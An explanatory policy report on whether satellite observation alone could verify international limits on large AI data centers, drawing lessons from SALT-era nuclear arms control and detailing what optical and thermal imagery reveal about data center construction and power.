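# AI restrictions that remote observation alone could verify

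## What would it mean to verify an AI limit without inspectors?

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks that the others are keeping to it. In arms control, this is done mainly by sending inspectors or by watching from outside, chiefly by satellite. Inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, cites those visits among its precedents. Soviet objections to foreign inspectors held up arms control for years. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering.

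Researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control or be misused on a large scale have proposed international limits on its development. These proposals face the same difficulty: a government is unlikely to restrict a militarily useful technology when it has only a rival's word that the rival will do the same. Inspectors could settle many doubts, but they would have to enter buildings that hold a company's trade secrets and perhaps a state's military computing.

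Inspections are hard to get even where both sides are used to them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, reached its expiry date in February 2026, and Russia had already suspended its participation. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an interim replacement that would rely on satellites, with some help from the side under observation. It concedes that cheating would remain possible but argues that such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than one with inspections. An AI limit checked from orbit would likewise provide less certainty than one with inspections, but states might be more willing to sign it.

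### What a verification system has to do

A hypothetical rule might bar any party from building a data center with more than 100 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. A megawatt is a million watts, and the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

Verifying a limit first requires defining a violation, which is hard when it's unclear what counts as one data center. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI data centers, groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand near each other, with 10 km as a rule of thumb. Under a cap of 100 MW per data center, for example, two 60 MW halls 12 km apart would be two legal sites by that definition, but a stricter definition could count them as one illegal site because the owner can connect them by cable.

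An outside estimate of a site's power has a margin of error, so a reading of 110 MW could come from a site that is over the limit or one that is safely under it. The parties need to know in advance how far over the limit an estimate must be to count as a breach.

Finally, verification has to leave the other parties time to act. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a method should be very likely to detect non-compliance, and should do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. They treat enforcement, which is what the other parties then do about it (such as imposing sanctions or building again themselves), as a separate problem. But the slower the other parties are to respond, the earlier they need the warning.

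Arms controllers call verification "adequate" if it can reveal a significant violation in time to respond, even if it misses smaller ones. Under the invented rule, a 105 MW site that goes unnoticed for a year would do little harm, but a hidden site ten times that size could defeat the rule's purpose.

### National technical means, and what falls outside them

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own monitoring systems, used to check a treaty without entering the other party's territory. The term dates from the first US–Soviet strategic arms agreements, in 1972, whose drafters left it vague partly because Moscow disliked public talk of spy satellites. Those agreements also contained a non-interference clause, in which each side promised not to obstruct the other's NTM.

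Wasil and colleagues apply the term to AI. They sort ten ways of detecting violations into three categories by whose cooperation each needs.

| Category | Methods | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | None from the suspected state |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers | The suspected state admits visitors |
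| Hardware-dependent | Chips that reveal their location, chips that report forbidden uses | Chip-making countries and manufacturers accept design rules |

The paper's top row covers more than the treaty term does. An engineer who talks to a foreign government is useful, but she is not a technical means, and no non-interference clause would protect her. Customs records and bank transfers are not technical means either. Energy monitoring qualifies only in part, because the paper includes both thermal images taken from orbit, which count, and grid data obtained by espionage, which does not. This report uses the narrower idea of remote observation, meaning evidence that sensors outside a state's territory and airspace collect without its cooperation. That excludes inspections, self-reporting chips, and flights by consent, such as those under the Open Skies Treaty, in which one country's camera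 planes crossed another's territory.

Cooperative measures fall between remote observation and inspection. The observed state takes steps to make itself easier to observe, but no inspectors enter the country. In the nuclear proposal above, a party would open its silo doors as a satellite passed. A data center operator could declare its sites or leave its cooling equipment uncovered.

The distinction between remote observation and inspection matters because a government can withdraw its consent and send inspectors home, but it cannot as easily keep a satellite from passing overhead. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite and infrared images will probably help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites, since the images show inspectors where to look. Without inspectors, suspicions about a building remain unresolved until more images or another kind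 of evidence settle the matter. Wasil and colleagues write that national technical means (NTM) are also weak at detecting violations in software and violations that are deliberately well hidden.

### From a calculation to a building

Proposals for AI limits usually attach them to compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Developers also need data and algorithms, but those fit on a disk and can be carried across borders undetected. Large amounts of compute need specialized chips, which few factories can make, and the chips need buildings and electricity. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Wasil and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs of 2024 used roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs.

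SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates the links from chip to power line. Its first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", according to a company filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch takes the 210 MW to be the power of the servers, the machines that contain the processors, memory and networking. That is about 1.9 kilowatts per processor. Epoch's standard assumption is that other computing equipment in the building adds 14 percent, which brings the total to 239 MW. Practically all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building. In a satellite image from September 2025, Epoch counted 121 air-cooled chillers at the site, enough to support about 200 MW.

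The 239 MW figure is the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing equipment. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, power-supply losses, lighting and other overheads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 has 130 MW of facility power, of which 30 MW goes to overheads.

Power draw, by contrast, is the electricity a site is using at a given moment. According to Epoch's figures, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because machines stand idle or need maintenance. The example site would therefore draw 78 to 104 MW on average. It could accurately be called a 100 MW, a 130 MW or a 90 MW data center, so a treaty that capped "power" without specifying which measure it meant would invite disputes as soon as the parties checked the figures.

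Even PUE is calculated in two ways. Operators normally report an average based on a year's energy use, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak figure, facility capacity divided by IT capacity, and assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The peak is slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

The Memphis numbers also show that remote observation alone can't verify a limit on training runs. Epoch rates that first cluster as equal to 278,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at the theoretical maximum. The cluster would take five hours to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations at that rate, or fifteen hours at a third of it. So a cluster of this size could in principle match the computation behind a leading model of 2024 in less than a day, and the building would look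 the same from above whether it did that or answered customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorized training runs from unauthorized data centers, and remote observation is mainly useful for detecting the data centers.

### How large the sites are

Epoch AI's database listed these as the five largest known AI data centers by IT power at the end of November 2026. The last column shows compute divided by power.

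| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100 equivalents) | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 1,210 |

The 99 sites in the database had a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, 1.3 times as much. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW.

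These figures change quickly. Three days earlier, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle first, Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW. The 300 MW increase for Colossus 2, in Memphis, came from Epoch revising its entry, not from new capacity installed in those three days. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that a still larger site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will reach 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028.

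Epoch's database is an imperfect guide to what a treaty monitor could know. Most of its sites are in the United States, and Epoch estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch also supplements remote observation with building permits, air-quality permits, company announcements and sometimes drone footage. A government with something to hide would publish none of that. But intelligence agencies have better satellites than the commercial ones Epoch rents, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says they probably already know where the large data centers are.

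### The candidate limits and four tests

The limits that might suit remote observation all concern large physical objects:

- a freeze on building new large data centers;
- a cap on the facility power of any one site;
- a ban on gigawatt-scale sites;
- a halt to new fabs, the factories that make chips, or to new machines for EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest chip features.

Local freezes on data center construction already exist. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports one that a Texas city adopted over utility costs, environmental effects and grid reliability. Denton can enforce its freeze by withholding approvals, but a foreign government would have to judge compliance by whether ground was being cleared.

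Whether a site falls under a limit depends on how the limit defines power. Two sites in the table exceed a gigawatt of IT power. Stargate Abilene would also exceed a gigawatt if the limit counted facility power, assuming a PUE of 1.3.

Four questions apply to each of these limits.

1. Is the limited thing visible from outside? Data halls, substations and rows of chillers are. Chips are not, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts while defending the use of images for construction progress and rough estimates of capacity.

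2. Can an observer tell it apart from things the agreement permits? *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of data center construction as feasible within a year, but doubts that images can separate AI data centers from others, and expects some confusion with other industrial buildings too. Epoch is more confident on the industrial buildings, since cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation rarely appear together at a warehouse. A rule that covered every large data center would avoid the harder distinction, at the cost of restricting ordinary cloud computing.

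3. Would the observer see a violation before it pays off? According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2 was much faster, helped by a building that already stood there: land clearing beside it began in February 2025, and Epoch dates the first working cluster to October. That leaves less than eight months in which to notice the work, agree on what it is and do something about it. Training a model on the finished machines adds some time, though perhaps not much.

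4. Does the visible thing still track the capability that matters? Power is only a stand-in for compute. New Carlisle has a quarter more IT power than Abilene and a fifth less compute, largely because their chips differ. The relation also shifts over time. Since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for compute has doubled every seven, so each megawatt supports more calculation than it used to. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations. A cap written in megawatts would therefore loosen every year, even if every party kept to it.

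## Why could missile silos be counted from orbit, and what did the count miss?

The first US–Soviet limit on long-range nuclear missiles had the same weakness as a cap written in megawatts. Satellites could check it and both sides largely kept to it, but what it limited mattered less each year. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. In 1972, SALT I produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, on defenses against missiles, and an interim agreement on the missiles themselves. SALT II, a longer treaty on missiles and bombers, followed in 1979.

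### The 1972 freeze

The *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1972) was mainly a freeze on construction. In Article I, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building additional fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. Most of these launchers were silos, reinforced shafts in the ground that each hold one missile ready to fire. Each side could finish the silos it was already building when it signed in May, and could put newer missiles in old silos. The agreement capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but above 656 and 740 respectively, each new tube had to replace an older launcher. The agreement was to last five years, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

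A freeze preserves any inequality that exists when it starts. The Soviet Union had recently overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and the freeze kept it ahead. A freeze on large data centers would likewise favor the country that had built the most, and most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American.

Article V, which covered verification, did not provide for inspectors. It prohibited interference with national technical means (NTM) and the use of "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification, but neither side had to change its existing construction practices.

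These promises protected satellites only while they were checking the agreement's own provisions, as Harris pointed out in *Breakout*, a classified study drafted for the US arms control agency in about 1976. Each side had virtually no legal duty to leave the other's satellites alone when they gathered other intelligence. Concealment that was already routine in 1972 could also continue. If a data center treaty copied Article V word for word, a government that had roofed over its cooling equipment before signing could argue that the roofs were existing practice.

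### Why the negotiators counted launchers

The agreement limited launchers rather than the warheads both sides feared or the missiles that deliver them. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the former arms control official Sidney Graybeal testified that American planners had switched from missiles to launchers in about 1966 because satellites and other national technical means (NTM) could monitor launchers more easily.

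Satellites could count missile silos because silos are large, can't move, and take so long to dig that a satellite passes overhead many times before the work is finished. Silos also have practically no use except launching missiles, so an observer who identified one didn't have to work out its purpose.

Missiles are harder to count from orbit than silos. In *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, Lowenthal (1982) explains that an outside observer can see raw materials arriving at a factory and workers changing shifts, but can't tell what the factory makes unless the product comes out into view. Warheads are even harder to count. Lowenthal writes that once a missile is in its silo, only physical inspection can reliably show how many warheads it carries.

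Large data centers resemble missile silos in their size and fixed location. However, they are built faster than arms controllers were used to, and unlike silos, they have more than one use, since the same hall can train an AI model or run a bank's software.

Article I also limited the freeze to "fixed" launchers, the kind that satellites could count best. American negotiators had wanted to ban missile launchers that move on land, which would have been the hardest to find, but the Soviet side would not agree. The United States settled for a statement of its own that it would consider such launchers inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

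### Disputes over what the satellites saw

Even a silo's purpose was sometimes unclear. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet missile fields. If they were for missiles, they violated Article I. Soviet officials replied that they were protected control rooms for launch crews. The United States gradually agreed as more intelligence arrived, and closed the matter in early 1977.

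That exchange took place in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the two governments set up in December 1972 to handle questions about compliance. Each side appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in private at least twice a year, usually in Geneva. The SCC had no judge and issued no verdicts, so a complaint led to an explanation, a negotiation, a change in behavior, or no result at all.

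A State Department account that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing shows how this worked. Several of its cases would have close equivalents at a data center.

American crews had long put small shelters over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. From 1973 they used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, several times larger than before, which stayed up for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment. The United States said the shelters kept the weather out, and in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The Soviet Union still objected, and the United States stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then banned any shelter over a silo that impeded verification, whatever the reason for it. This was a better rule than the original one, because satellite images don't show why a cover was put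 up. A data center treaty could apply the same rule to covers over chillers and substations.

The interim agreement barred the parties from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". The United States announced its own definition on the last day of the talks. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was big enough that the United States protested in 1975, but the deployment was not a violation because the two sides had never agreed on a definition. SALT II eventually defined "heavy" by weight. A freeze on "large" data centers would repeat the mistake if it left one party to announce its own definition of "large".

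The Soviet Union could add submarine launchers only if it dismantled old launchers. By early 1976 it was behind schedule in dismantling 41 land-based launchers, and it admitted this before the Americans raised it. The United States demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers start sea trials until the work was done, and the Soviet Union complied.

Graybeal concluded from this record that agreed definitions of the items being limited were essential, but that the ban on concealment should stay general, because a precise list of forbidden methods would encourage the other side to develop methods the list didn't cover. He also valued the privacy of the meetings because it let delegates discuss an ambiguous site before the press declared it a violation.

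These methods were slow, but that was tolerable because each side had more than a thousand missiles, so one disputed silo could hardly change the balance. The question of the control rooms went unresolved for more than three years, which is longer than it takes to build the largest data centers.

### How SALT II counted what satellites couldn't see

By the late 1970s the two sides also wanted to limit missiles that carry several warheads into space and release each toward its own target. These warheads are called MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. From above, a silo that contains such a missile can look the same as one that doesn't. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) dealt with this through counting rules.

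The rules depended on flight tests. A missile has to fly before its owner can trust it, and radars could observe the section that releases the warheads as it aimed and let go of each one. Lowenthal cites testimony by Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before it is reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to know what the weapon could do. The negotiators turned those observations into presumptions:

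- If a type of missile had flown with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as a MIRVed missile, even if some carried only one.
- If a type of launcher had been tested with a MIRVed missile, or contained or launched one, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used for tests and training.
- Any MIRV launcher that a party built or converted in future had to look different from other launchers on the outside.
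- Existing types of missile could carry no more warheads than the largest number in their past tests. For the American Minuteman III this was seven and for the Soviet SS-18 it was ten.

The treaty allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in all, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Up to 1,200 of these could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and up to 820 of those could be on land. In two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, every silo counted as a MIRV launcher regardless of what was in it.

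Such rules work by overcounting. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but said that it had put only three on each missile, and in SALT II it promised not to add more. Lowenthal doubted that either side could accept such a promise under a stricter treaty. If the parties instead assumed that each missile carried its tested maximum, the 550 Minuteman IIIs would count as 3,850 warheads when they actually carried 1,650. He also noted that a government that has to count seven warheads on a missile has a reason to install all seven.

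Aircraft had to be counted differently, because a single design can serve as a bomber, a fuel tanker or a submarine hunter. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to NTM that showed it couldn't do a bomber's job. A missing bomb bay would presumably qualify, but different paint would not. The Soviet Union agreed to make 31 Myasishchev tankers that resembled its bombers visibly different within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

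The useful part of that rule is that the party that wanted an exemption had to make the aircraft look exempt, so the other party did not have to prove that it was a bomber. Under a similar rule for data centers, every hall above a certain size would count as an AI facility until its owner gave it a visible feature that ruled AI out. It's hard to think of such a feature, because an AI data center differs from an ordinary one mostly in its chips and network cables, which are indoors. The presumption could therefore apply to data centers, but owners probably could not earn exemptions the same way.

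The US Senate did not approve SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force. Both governments still observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The best-known dispute of the period was about a radar. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward. A large radar in the interior could help guide interceptor missiles, and with enough of them a state might defend its whole territory, which the treaty was meant to prevent. But the parties had also agreed that their limits on large radars would not apply to those that tracked objects in space or served as national technical means of verification (NTM).

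In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-story structure in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. Analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. It stood almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's northeastern border, and its antenna faced across Soviet territory. The US government called it an illegal early-warning radar, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites.

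The images provided strong evidence about the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that the antenna pointed in an ideal direction for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and a poor one for tracking satellites. But the purpose still had to be inferred, and the Soviet government could go on denying that the radar was for early warning. In an internal note in December 1986, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inland, and recorded that the Americans had received numerous explanations about space tracking.

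More observation did not end the argument. In 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture of the Krasnoyarsk radar station from a commercial Swedish satellite-image company, and Moscow let American visitors tour the site that same year. Soviet officials responded with accusations of their own, including that a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, violated the ABM Treaty. They later offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk station if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

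In October 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar, begun about a decade earlier, had violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that he called the project a blunder that had made Washington wary of signing further agreements.

The satellites missed a ten-story building for several years, and after they found it, the two governments took six more years to agree on what it was. The second delay is more instructive because better satellites would not have prevented it. The first photographs showed the building's location and orientation, which would have been enough to settle the question if the treaty had banned every large radar in the interior of a country. But the treaty made an exception for space tracking, so the building's legality depended on what its owner meant to do with it.

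The same gap could also bring an honest state under suspicion. In 1975 the Soviet side suggested that an American radar on Alaska's Shemya Island was a forbidden ABM radar, while the United States said it was for verification, space tracking and early warning.

An AI treaty that banned large data centers "for training advanced models" would invite a dispute like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose at every site, because the owner could always say that the building was for cloud storage or weather forecasting. The parties would also have much less time to settle it, since a disputed data center could finish many training runs in six months. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years but did limited military harm, because one radar could not defend a continent.

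### More warheads in the same number of silos

Both sides legally added warheads under the launcher limit, which was arguably worse for arms control than the Krasnoyarsk violation. Under the freeze, the Soviet Union had about 1,410 modern silo-based missiles, at first with one warhead each. If each of its 740 submarine launchers also carried one, it had roughly 2,150 warheads around 1972. By December 1979 it had 1,398 land-based launchers and 950 on submarines, about 9 percent more in total. But by 1982, according to Lowenthal's figures, each side had approximately 7,500 ballistic missile warheads.

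The United States had started to deploy MIRVs before it signed, so its warhead total was already rising in 1972. Lowenthal's figures for three of the main missile types show how many more warheads than launchers there were ten years later.

| Missile | Number in 1982 | Warheads carried | Warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, silos) | 550 | 1,650 | 3 |
| Poseidon (US, submarines) | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 9–10 |
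| SS-18 (Soviet, silos) | 308 | 2,108 | 6.8 on average |

The 308 SS-18s alone carried 1.5 times as many warheads as all the modern Soviet silos had held at the start. The 870 American launchers in the table carried at least 4,530 warheads, rather than the 870 they would have carried with single-warhead missiles.

An American negotiator recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that by the end of 1978 he thought the talks were about the wrong thing, because "launchers don't kill". A deal that had looked good at the start of SALT II was losing its value as the Soviet Union added warheads and made them more accurate. Harris had already described the general problem that negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify, even when other things matter more to the balance.

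SALT II slowed the process, but its limits came late and were high. A Soviet land-based force of 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s with six each would have carried 6,152 warheads while complying with the treaty's MIRV limits. No treaty capped the total number of warheads until START I in 1991.

### How far the comparison with data centers holds

A cap on data centers would presumably let operators put better chips in old halls, just as the interim agreement let each side put better missiles in old silos. A company that can't add megawatts has more reason to spend on better chips and algorithms, just as a government that can't add silos has more reason to add warheads to each one. Limits aren't the only reason for such improvements, though. The United States was deploying MIRVs before the freeze, and developers pursue efficiency now without any cap.

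Something like the SALT II counting rules might work for chips. The parties could treat every megawatt as if it powered the most efficient chip known, and lower the permitted megawatts whenever a more efficient one appeared. That would overcount older sites and, like Lowenthal's tested maximum, give every operator a reason to install the best chip available. It would also miss a chip a state had developed in secret. Still, chips are physical products, and manufacturers publish the performance of those they sell.

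The comparison with missiles fails for algorithms. Warheads became countable because each is a separate object, and because a new MIRVed missile needed many test flights that the other side could watch. Developers test a better training method in the same building that ran the old one, without changing how the building looks, and they can send the method to all their other sites within hours. Governments could also eliminate excess launchers by stripping out the cables, blowing up the silos and filling them with earth, but nobody can remove an algorithm that engineers already know.

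A rocket can also lift only so much, so negotiators could multiply the number of permitted launchers by the largest tested load to calculate the largest force a treaty would allow before they signed it. Negotiators of a data center cap can't do this calculation, because nobody knows how much AI developers will be able to do with a megawatt after five more years of research. They could compensate by lowering the cap over time, but they would then face a problem Lowenthal raised about deep cuts in missiles, which is that a smaller hidden force can upset the balance as the permitted forces shrink. A secret 100 MW site matters little while rivals openly run 1,000 MW sites, but it would matter a great deal once the treaty had reduced those sites to 100 MW.

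## What can satellites show about a large AI data center?

A monitor who already knows where a large data center is can see a lot in satellite images. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses, covers about 3.5 square kilometers, which Epoch AI measured by tracing the edge of the cleared land on free satellite images. The same method gave 0.39 square kilometers for Colossus, SpaceXAI's first site in Memphis, and about 11 for Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana. The computing halls take up a small part of these sites (a tenth of the campus at Abilene, where eight are planned), and an analyst learns more from the power and cooling equipment around them.

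Three kinds of satellite sensor could help. Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, and radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. Nearly all published satellite studies of data centers use optical images.

### What optical images show at each resolution

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten meters, so each pixel averages a patch of 100 square meters. The main Colossus building covers about 70,000 square meters, or some 700 pixels, which is enough to see its outline and notice when the roof goes on. The cooling fans at Google's data center in Omaha are 5.5 meters across, too small to make out at that resolution, but each would span 11 pixels in a 50-centimeter image.

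Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 to date land clearing and roofing because its images are free and frequent. Identifying equipment requires sharper images. In its 2026 study of data center imagery, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) sets the threshold at a resolution of 50 centimeters for most features, while Epoch prefers 30 centimeters or finer to count the fans on each cooling unit. The table combines their guidance.

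| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Bare ground with a clear boundary | 10 m |
| Data hall | Very large building, usually with a flat, pale roof | 10 m for the outline |
| Substation | Gray slab with transformers and thin steel frames | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, beside a hall | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm |
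| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer to count the fans |

Commercial satellites have offered this much detail for years. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) lists one, launched in 2014, with a resolution of 31 centimeters, and says that sharper images are no longer critical for monitoring nuclear sites. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to FAS. Governments can easily afford that, but the price is an obstacle for independent researchers.

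### How to tell a data center from a warehouse

The surroundings of a building help show whether it is a data center, since many kinds of buildings have large pale roofs. If only trucks and loading bays surround it, FAS treats it as a probable warehouse. Epoch looks for a combination of cooling equipment outside the halls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A large AI data center needs cooling because its chips produce a great deal of heat, generators to keep the chips running when the grid fails, and a substation to connect it to high-voltage lines, because it uses as much power as a town.

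Hospitals also have backup generators, and factories also have substations. Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three features, mainly because an AI data center has so much of it for its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a survey in which 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of buildings that size or smaller. An AI facility with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat and could fit into 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it would be unusual for a building that small.

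Smaller sites stand out less. At a tenth of that size, Koopmanschap and Barten expect air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 chips could fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Abilene and Colossus 2 also use air-cooled chillers, but in long rows that supermarkets don't have.

Even some very large sites lack one of the three features. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. For now, a state could copy this design to make its data centers look more like warehouses, but Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips concentrate more power in less space.

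An analyst can miss a substation that is indoors. In China, substations often sit inside a plain rectangular building, although the cables coming out of it remain visible. FAS found that operators in the United Arab Emirates and other hot, dry places may also put them indoors to control the temperature. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in every country. An analyst can also wrongly attribute a nearby substation to a data center when it serves another customer.

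Analysts can misidentify equipment even when they can see it clearly. Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it might have missed a smaller mistake. FAS drew most of its visual guidelines from American sites, so such errors are more likely in countries where analysts have fewer confirmed examples to learn from.

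### Watching a site go up

Optical images are most useful during construction, when each stage changes a large area of ground. According to FAS, the usual order is site clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, then cooling and electrical equipment, and finally commissioning, when the operator tests and starts up the systems.

FAS tried this on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. FAS compared Khazna's announcements with images that anyone can view for free.

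| Date of image | What it showed | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards with vehicles and storage units | Nothing about this location yet |
| October 14, 2024 | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground | October 15: work had begun, and the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | The dark line was a road in its early stages | |
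| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east | April 21: the "steel structures" were complete, and the first phase was due in December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | A metal framework near completion, with the eastern end still exposed | |
| November 13, 2025 | A roof well under way | |

The October 2024 announcement was accurate, but the claim that the steelwork was finished was almost certainly false, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. The April image alone leaves a small doubt, because Khazna had another 18 days to finish before its press release. The later images remove that doubt, because they show the framework only nearing completion four months after the company had called it finished.

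FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The SALT negotiators faced a similar ambiguity over "heavy" missiles. A treaty could avoid this problem by naming stages that an outsider can recognize, such as a finished roof. Khazna's revised date fits the images better than its first one did, so a monitor could have used the images to predict a delay as well as to check a statement about the past.

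But Khazna had said what the Ajman building was before the study began. The images from May 2024 showed two yards that could have become a factory or a shopping center. Chillers and substations usually arrive after the roof, which was still unfinished in November 2025. So for most of those 18 months, a monitor who didn't know about the announcement would have seen a very large building going up, but not the equipment that marks a data center. FAS itself warns that optical images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

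Before the roof goes on, satellite images of the foundations may show where the racks of computers will stand. FAS suggests that analysts could use this to estimate the number of rows, though FAS did not attempt such a count at Ajman. Images can also show that building has stopped, as Epoch's did when work on the second phase of Fairwater paused in January 2025. Such images could help a party that had agreed to a freeze show that it was complying.

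### Whether the site is running

Optical images become much less useful after construction ends. Cars in the parking lot show that people are at work but little else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes two buildings at Abilene as "likely fully operational" based on an image from September 26, 2025, but this is an inference, since a photograph can't show that a machine is switched on. Epoch sometimes settles the question with thermal images from drones, but a foreign monitor could not fly drones over the site without permission.

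Thermal satellites might also be able to identify a working data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and its cooling run constantly. An ordinary roof heats up in the sun and cools at night.

The best-known example is a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, released in December 2025 by SatVu (2025), a British firm that sells such images. The image has a resolution of 3.5 meters, and heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards distinguished active parts of the site from dormant ones. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, most likely took the image in 2023, before failing in December of that year.

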